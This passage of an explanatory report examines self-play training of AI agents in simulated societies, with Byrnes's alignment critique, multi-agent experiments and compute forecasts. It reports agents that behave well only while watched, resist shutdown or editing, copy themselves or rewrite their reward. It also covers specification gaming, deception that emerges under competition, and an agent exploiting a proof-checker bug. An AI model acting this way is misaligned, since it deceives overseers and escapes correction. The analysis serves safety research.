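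Ngo conceded this was a concern, but hoped timing would make a big difference. Fine-tuning an agent to run a company might begin when 99% of its training was over, whereas obedience training could begin at 20%, before its motives had settled. He thought even 99% was too low for the comparison with humans, since ten thousand years of civilisation are about 0.005% of the roughly 200 million years since the first mammals. He also noted that developers can write instructions to oppose whatever motives the agents have, which is much harder within a real job. Early training may well help, but by the time an agent understands instructions, it may already have learned to want other things.

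In later posts, Ngo looked for environments in which obedience would be useful to the agents themselves. For example, a powerful agent that sees little of its surroundings would benefit from following the directions of a weaker agent that sees more and shares its goal. Agents could get far more practice at obedience this way than from human instructors. But an agent might learn to obey other artificial agents without learning to obey humans, who are very different from anything it has met. Ngo recommended varied training and thorough testing to guard against this, and expected direct human involvement to be too expensive for more than a small part of the process.

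### Silver's case for simulation

David Silver, whose start-up Ineffable Intelligence plans to train agents in simulation, considers simulation an advantage for safety. He told WIRED in an interview published on 27 April 2026 that simulation lets developers watch how agents treat one another, including less capable agents.

The way a strong agent treats a weak one is close to what people most need to know about a system that might surpass them. In a simulation, developers can set up such encounters thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. They can vary how weak the other agent is, whether it has something worth taking, and whether anyone is likely to find out if it is mistreated. A chatbot company, by contrast, mostly learns how its model treats people by releasing it to them. Developers using a simulation can also discard an agent that behaves badly and start again from an earlier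 copy.

The difficulty comes when agents can plan around the test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the kind of agents Silver wants to build, describes the normal way of fixing them as a loop: train the agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if the result is wrong. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he accepts that this works well now and will keep working for some time. But an agent that is good enough at planning will treat being switched off or edited as another obstacle to prepare for, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, and it could then behave well only for as long as anyone is watching.

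An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that language models are already so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test how the models behave when they think nobody is watching. Those models have read a great deal about AI testing. An agent that had never encountered anything outside its village would have less reason to suspect that it was in a simulation, which is a point in Silver's favour. But this advantage would disappear once developers taught the agent about the real world so that it could do useful work there.

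Keeping an agent in a simulation also does not limit how capable it becomes. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, explains why a system trained entirely in a data centre could still leave humans with very little chance of competing with or controlling it.

Silver's investors have published little about how the company would handle these problems. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) has a section on building the system safely. The section says the technology's course depends heavily on who builds it and praises Silver for thinking carefully about the consequences, but it does not describe a method.

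### Raising agents to care about one another

Softmax, a start-up co-founded by Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of Twitch, wants agents to learn to care about the groups they belong to by growing up in shared worlds. It calls this approach "organic alignment" and models it on the body, whose cells serve the whole without a supervisor directing each one. In its open-source project Metta, Softmax puts learning agents into grid worlds to study how social ties such as kinship affect cooperation.

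The argument for training agents among other agents is that they might come to care about one another, which would make their good behaviour less dependent on obedience. An obedient system is only as safe as its instructions, and control gets harder as the system becomes more capable than the people giving them. Parents raise their children among other people, and most children come to care about some of those people, which helps keep them decent without lifelong supervision. Agents with similar attachments might behave well in situations that no instruction had covered. On this view, removing the multi-agent world to make training safer would be a mistake, because good motives come from it.

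The experiments on cooperation give limited support. Rosseau and colleagues' agents helped their relatives only because kinship was part of the reward, and Melting Pot's reward-sharing agents often did badly with strangers. An agent can also cooperate for selfish reasons when it expects to meet the same partners again. Byrnes warns against assuming that an agent that benefits from cooperating 95% of the time will also cooperate the other 5%. To demonstrate Softmax's idea, an experiment would have to show agents cooperating in that 5% even though they could tell those cases apart from the rest.

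The agents might also care about each other but not about people. A community of cells protects itself against outsiders, and people would be outsiders to a society of agents that had formed without them.

### Byrnes's criticism

Byrnes was responding to Silver and Sutton's plan to combine measured signals into a reward that users can steer. He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience, but he thinks their plan for its motives would produce something like a human sociopath, cooperative when that serves its purposes and indifferent to whether people live or die.

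His first objection is that a powerful agent could engage in specification gaming far more extreme than a language tutor drilling a student for an exam. If the reward for improving a user's fitness depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, the agent could force the user to exercise for ever, or take the step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years could bribe the examiner, or earn or steal money around the world in case it became useful.

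Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that a system whose goal was human well-being, and which understood people's signals of distress, would change course as soon as making paperclips began to upset them. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research was needed. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signals of happiness can get more of them by coercing people or altering them. He calls the possible mixes of measurements a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that adjusting the mix does not help if every mix leads to dangerous behaviour when a capable agent pursues it.

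A second problem would remain even with a better-chosen reward, because the agent could still act against it. Many reinforcement learning agents compare plans using a learned estimate of how much reward each will bring, and that estimate can be wrong about a plan unlike any the agent has tried. Normally the agent tries the plan, receives the actual reward and corrects the estimate. If the plan is to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, the correction comes too late. People can also act against their reward, for example by refusing an addictive drug that would feel good or taking medication that stops alcohol from being enjoyable. Whoever designed the reward would see such behaviour as a failure.

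Byrnes's most important claim for a simulated society is that observing others does not make an agent care about them. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what he wants and how to get ice cream. Most people also feel some desire to fit in with him or to see him get what he wants, but that desire comes from innate drives. An agent without such drives would use its understanding of others only for its own goals, as a hunter does when predicting where an animal will run. Years of trade and negotiation could therefore make agents excellent at understanding others without making them any kinder.

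Byrnes considers today's language models a partial exception because pre-training turns what a model observes directly into what it does. A model that learns to predict the next word of a kind reply also learns to write kind replies. An agent that learns only from reward has no such mechanism. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the system Ineffable intends to build as having "No pre-training. No imitation." For self-play agents that do start with pre-training, it provides a usable language and may also be the main source of whatever decency they have. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, Byrnes still expected ruthless AI, although current models seem friendly.

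One reply to Byrnes is that a simulation might produce kindness, as evolution did in a world full of competition. Developers would need to let the rewards evolve too, as DeepMind did on a small scale in Capture the Flag, because evolution made humans kind by changing what they find rewarding. Agents that learn under a fixed reward for food can discover that kindness gets them more food, but their reward stays the same. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists and is trying to work out how the human brain's social drives operate. Nobody yet knows how to write such a reward, so he is right that Silver and Sutton's sketch leaves the problem open. His confidence that the result would be sociopathic is harder to justify, because it rests on reasoning about systems that do not exist.

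### Aggression and deception in experiments

The experiments so far concern the behaviour of much simpler agents, so they cannot show what a general agent would want. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two agents collected apples worth 1 point each. Either could fire a beam, and an agent hit twice was removed from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earned no points. The agents learned to leave each other alone when apples were plentiful, but fired often when apples were scarce.

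A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a scarce patch yields one apple every two steps, two agents share the apples equally, and removing a rival for 20 steps takes 4 steps of aiming. The attacker gives up 1 apple while aiming and then collects 10 instead of 5, for a net gain of 4. If there are enough apples for each agent to pick one at every step, the attacker loses 4 apples while aiming and gains nothing. The aggression is a by-product of a reward for apples, as Ngo's argument would predict, but it disappears when apples are plentiful.

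Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in this game. In a second game, two wolves earned more if both were near the prey when it was caught, and larger networks led to more cooperation. Greater ability seems to have helped the agents learn whichever strategy was more complicated, and the designers' rules determined whether that strategy was hostile.

Aggression can even look beneficial to a developer who tracks only the food supply. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), agents collected apples that grew back more slowly as a patch emptied, and not at all once it was bare. As the agents became better at collecting, they stripped the patches and everyone's income fell. Later they learned to remove one another with a beam, which left fewer agents collecting at any time, and the apples recovered.

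Competition can also encourage deception in language models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models with about eight billion parameters to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audience members, played by another language model, chose between competing texts, and the writers learned from their choices. These were the headline results:

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
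|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models became less honest even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. This is closer to Ngo's concern than the apple games are, because the models started with fairly good habits and competition weakened them. The percentages are relative increases, so the 188.6% figure means that disinformation nearly tripled, not that most posts contained it. A language model also judged which texts were harmful, and real audiences might punish lies that simulated ones accept. The results also do not isolate the effect of having a rival, since a single model trained to please the same audience might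 learn to exaggerate too.

Shah and colleagues' 2026 experiment bears more directly on Silver's question about weaker agents. Two agents joined by a tendon cooperated when they were equally strong, but when one was stronger, it dominated the other. This is only a small piece of evidence, because the agents were very simple and the tendon forced them to interfere with each other. But it means that good behaviour among equals, which is what self-play mostly produces, is a poor test of how an agent would treat others much weaker than itself.

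## The argument from evolution, the cost and the forecasts

Byrnes and Silver disagree about what agents raised in a simulation would want, but both expect that learning from experience could produce very powerful AI. The best general reason to think so is that evolution produced people after animals had competed and cooperated for hundreds of millions of years, with nobody to design or teach them. A rich enough simulation might produce general intelligence in the same way.

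The argument is older than modern self-play. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses versions by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec drew an analogy with flight, which birds and bats showed to be possible long before engineers managed it. Investors still use the argument. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence* (Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues) contrasts AI trained on human output with evolution, which had no existing intelligence to imitate.

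The comparison with flight only supports the claim that intelligence can be built somehow. Building it in a simulated society requires three further claims:

- Life among other animals drove the growth of intelligence, so a simulation can simplify the rest of nature.
- Evolution did not need extraordinary luck.
- People can afford enough computing power to do something similar.

### Whether social life was the driver

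The anthropologist Robin Dunbar made the first claim scientifically respectable in the 1990s. According to his social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains to keep track of allies, rivals and the relationships between them. His main evidence was that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain. Sutskever's theory about standing in the tribe is a version of this idea.

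In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) tested whether diet or group size predicts brain size across more than 140 primate species. Once they allowed for body size and how closely the species were related, diet predicted brain size but group size did not. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters of the same weight. Fruit is harder to find than leaves because it ripens in different places at different times, and it also provides more energy.

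Defenders of the social hypothesis reply that fruit may supply the energy for a large brain without being the reason large brains evolved. That is a fair point, since a correlation can't separate the two. They also prefer to measure the neocortex rather than the whole brain. But if group size mattered as much as the hypothesis suggests, its effect should have shown up in a sample this large.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to separate causes with a mathematical model. A female divides her energy between brain, reproductive and other tissue as she grows. A bigger brain makes her better at getting food but uses more energy. They varied the mix of challenges she faced and looked for the one that produced a brain and body of human size:

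| Kind of challenge | Share in the best-fitting mix |
|---|---|
| One individual against nature | 60% |
| A group cooperating against nature | 30% |
| One group against another | 10% |
| One individual against another | About 0% |

Cooperation alone tended to make brains smaller, because individuals could rely on one another's skills. Difficult environments produced human-sized brains only when individuals kept benefiting from extra skill into adulthood. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, since people who learn from others can keep getting better at finding food.

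The shares depend on assumptions about how skill turns into food, and brain size is a crude measure of intelligence. Still, the result is a problem for the proposal, because self-play most faithfully reproduces competition between individuals, which contributed almost nothing in this model. If the model is roughly right, a simulation needs a world that is hard in itself and a way for agents to pass on what they learn. AdA's results fit this picture, because it learned to adapt quickly from a huge supply of tasks, without any opponents.

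### Whether evolution got lucky

Any species that asks how hard it is to evolve intelligence must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. They compare two universes, one where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence and another where only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet. We therefore may not be able to infer from our existence which universe we are in.

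Whether it does depends on how to reason from the fact that you exist, which is unsettled. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of them and know nothing else. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists, so heads and tails remain equally likely. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads.

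Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the universe where intelligence is common, even against very strong biological evidence. Many people find this implication hard to accept. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence doesn't settle whether intelligence is common, so we need evidence that the selection effect cannot have produced.

Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved memory and tool use separately. We would exist whether or not crows were clever, so their cleverness is real evidence that evolving a fairly sophisticated brain from a simple nervous system is not very hard. Octopus intelligence is further evidence against the social explanation, because octopuses mostly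 live alone.

This evidence leaves open how likely the first and last steps toward human-level intelligence were. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the origin of nervous systems could have been a fluke. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented that by getting there first. An octopus's brain might also be a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, as a chess program is for building a machine that can do other things.

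Timing provides more evidence. Suppose intelligence required n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets that complete all n steps within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

On Earth, evolution took about 4.4 billion years out of a possible 5.5 billion, so t/T is 0.8:

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
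|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | About 1 in 5 billion |

We can't rule out a few hard steps, but if there had been hundreds, we would be very unlikely to have evolved with a billion years to spare. The same model makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

I think this evidence supports the second claim moderately well, especially for the evolution from simple nervous systems to crows. A few hard steps would still greatly increase the computation needed. If only one suitable planet in a million produced human-level intelligence, reproducing the result reliably would take about a million simulated planets.

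### The computation that evolution did

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One of the estimates, the "evolution anchor", is the total amount of computation done by animals' nervous systems since they first appeared. In round numbers, it multiplies

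10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. The typical animal is similar to a tiny worm, and 10¹⁶ seconds stands for roughly a billion years. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10%, because most of the other anchors were based on the assumption that engineers would find a method that needs less computation.

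Shulman and Bostrom had worked from insects instead. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then added a factor of ten for other animals, which gave 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron for one second takes anywhere from about one operation, in a highly simplified model, to 10¹⁰ in a very detailed one. The cheapest version matches Cotra's figure and the most detailed is ten billion times more expensive. (They give a lower bound for the required computing speed that is about a thousand times less than their own inputs imply.)

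Ahuja and Schmidt revised Cotra's anchor as part of a mentorship programme and arrived at an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, a fifth of the original. They warned that some inputs vary by many orders of magnitude and that there is no clear way to convert operations into intelligence.

Developers rarely disclose the size of their largest training runs. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 used about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Cotra's figure is about 30 trillion times larger.

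### What could reduce the cost

Evolution was a very inefficient way to produce intelligence because it did not select specifically for it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection went into other contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so selection often worked against them. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid these inefficiencies and give agents tests that get gradually harder, much as POET does with its obstacle courses.

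Nobody knows how much this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all we know. The answer decides whether the project is feasible. Genewein and colleagues attribute the fourfold annual growth to hardware that gets about 1.5 times better per dollar and spending that grows about 2.5 times. Applying those rates to Cotra's figure, and assuming that today's largest run costs $1 billion, gives:

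| Saving over evolution | Operations needed | Years until a run is that large | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁴¹ | 22 | Over $500 quadrillion |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10³⁶ | 14 | About $400 trillion |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10³¹ | 6 | About $200 billion |

The world produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so the first two rows are impossible on this schedule. If spending stopped growing and only hardware improved, closing the full gap would take more than 75 years. Self-play therefore needs to be roughly ten orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution to be affordable soon.

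Better algorithms could close part of the gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that all forms of progress together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, which would close the full gap in about 14 years. But researchers measured the gains from algorithms on tasks such as recognising images and predicting text, where success is easy to define. Cotra was more cautious and allowed better algorithms to reduce the evolution anchor by about five orders of magnitude by 2100.

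A saving of 25 orders of magnitude seems implausibly large. It would reduce Cotra's figure to 10¹⁶ operations, which a good graphics card can do within minutes, whereas OpenAI Five used close to 10²³ operations to learn one video game. This is weak evidence about what a richer world might produce, but it suggests that competition alone will not bring a large saving.

### What the estimate leaves out

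Cotra's figure covers only nervous systems. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, but a simulation has to compute its world as well as its agents. Shulman and Bostrom think the world need not be very realistic, and that one designed to reward abstract reasoning might even work better than nature. If the world had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, simulating it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

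Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author on the "era of experience", is less optimistic about simulation. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its understanding. This suggests that an agent would still have a lot to learn after leaving a simulation, though it doesn't rule out a simulation producing general intelligence.

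The estimate also assumes that the run works the first time. OpenAI's hide-and-seek researchers had to fix their simulated environment after the hiders learned to leave the play area and keep running, but the fix cost little. A similar flaw discovered late in a $200 billion run could waste most of the money.

Computing power may not be the main bottleneck for self-play, although Epoch AI describes Cotra's framework as treating it as a key one. With unlimited computing power, researchers could run any simulated world they could write, but they would still need to know which world and which reward to choose.

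### Ineffable Intelligence

The most prominent company now working on something like this route is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set it up in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, then Europe's largest seed round, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

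In September the company gave six recruits the title of cofounder. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Czarnecki was also lead author on the paper that compared games to spinning tops, and Oh will run reinforcement learning. In *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, Constantin (2026) describes the hiring as rebuilding one specific team from an earlier era of DeepMind.

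Few people know more about self-play, but AlphaStar is an odd precedent for Ineffable, because it relied on human games and Ineffable intends to do without any imitation.

Huang and Lin, who are among the company's investors, describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs by acting in "a world built to teach it". Silver has talked about watching simulated agents deal with one another, so the plan seems to include more than one agent. There is no public account of what the world contains, what the agents earn reward for, or how much of the learning would come from competition, which are the parts where earlier attempts got stuck.

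Constantin noted in September that Ineffable had no product after ten months. It does not appear to have published any research results either. That isn't a bad sign for a young company with a long-term aim, but it means the $5 billion valuation reflects Silver's record and ideas and is not further evidence that the method works.

### The route that has worked so far

Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 by a different method. They pre-train a model on human text, then improve it through further stages that include reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have begun to use as much computation as pre-training, or more. Reinforcement learning has therefore become central to this method too, and it differs from Silver's plan mainly in its starting point.

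In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that dozens of volunteers ran its 17 million lines through a proof checker, and that the communities behind the checker certified it within a day. Genewein and colleagues list other achievements of 2026, including AI systems that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. No agent trained only in a simulated world has produced comparable results.

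Silver nevertheless expects this route to fail as a way to superintelligence. WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* quotes him comparing human data to a fossil fuel that provides a shortcut but will run out, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. According to Constantin's summary, Silver thinks language models only recombine what people have already written.

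The simplest form of that view is hard to maintain after the Riemann proof, since nobody had written the proof down, but a more careful version survives. Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier", meaning that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They think that if a modern model's training text contained only the science known before Newton, it would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

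This is probably the best current argument for training agents through interaction, but it has two weaknesses as an argument for a simulated society. First, Genewein and colleagues say new concepts about nature have to be tested against physical reality, and a simulation contains only the physics its programmers put in. Second, they think large groups of AI systems might go far beyond human abilities even if each system remained limited by human concepts.

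### Forecasts, old and new

In 2017, Sutskever forecast that experiments in a competitive simulation would yield the right algorithm for AGI by 2025. This was the boldest of the forecasts and the least accurate, as no simulation has produced anything close. His 2018 remark that larger language models would go "surprisingly far" understated how far they went.

OpenAI's more modest prediction in 2019, that skills would carry over better from more varied worlds, did well within the limits of XLand.

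In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom doubted that even a century of faster chips would be enough to repeat evolution by brute force. They assumed that computing power would take 6.7 years to grow tenfold. The computing power used in the largest training runs has since grown tenfold about every 20 months, mainly because companies spent far more on them. Their conclusion still holds, since spending cannot keep growing at that rate for long enough to reach the computing power needed to repeat evolution.

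Cotra gave a median date of 2052 for when transformative AI would become affordable, with a range from 2036 to 2100. That median now looks late. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. The group bases this forecast on progress in automating AI research, so the early date does not support simulated societies as a route to general intelligence. Simulated societies could even become less relevant if general AI arrives before anyone builds one, though automated researchers could also design better simulations.

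Genewein and colleagues consider systems beyond AGI that are more capable than large human organisations. They describe four pathways to such systems, which could all be followed at once: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI agents working together, and AI that improves AI. Legg, Hutter and Leibo, who are among the co-authors, wrote some of the main theoretical work on measuring intelligence and on autocurricula.

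Self-play in simulated worlds isn't one of the four pathways, but it appears mainly as a promising source of data for when human text runs short. The multi-agent pathway starts from systems that are already generally intelligent and organises them into something like automated companies or markets. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) go further and suggest that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents. They also appeal to evolution, arguing that its major transitions were highly social. But their society would include people and run in the real world, and it wouldn't need to develop intelligence from nothing.

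Genewein and colleagues are cautious about what groups of agents can achieve. Human organisations benefit from specialists, but today's groups of AI agents benefit mostly from doing more work in parallel. It is an open question whether many copies of one model can become much more capable together than separately.

They also list an "evaluation problem" that could stall progress on any pathway. Nobody knows how to produce a fast, detailed score for general intelligence that still works once AI systems surpass people. They consider remedies such as contests between agents and proposer-solver loops, but it is unclear how to turn these into a practical test of general ability. In one experiment they describe, agents at a simulated conference had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and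 the trick spread quickly. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

No forecast here gives a probability that agents learning from one another in a simulation will be the first to reach general intelligence. The closest is Cotra's 10% weight on the evolution anchor, which was a judgement about how much computation might be needed, whatever the method.
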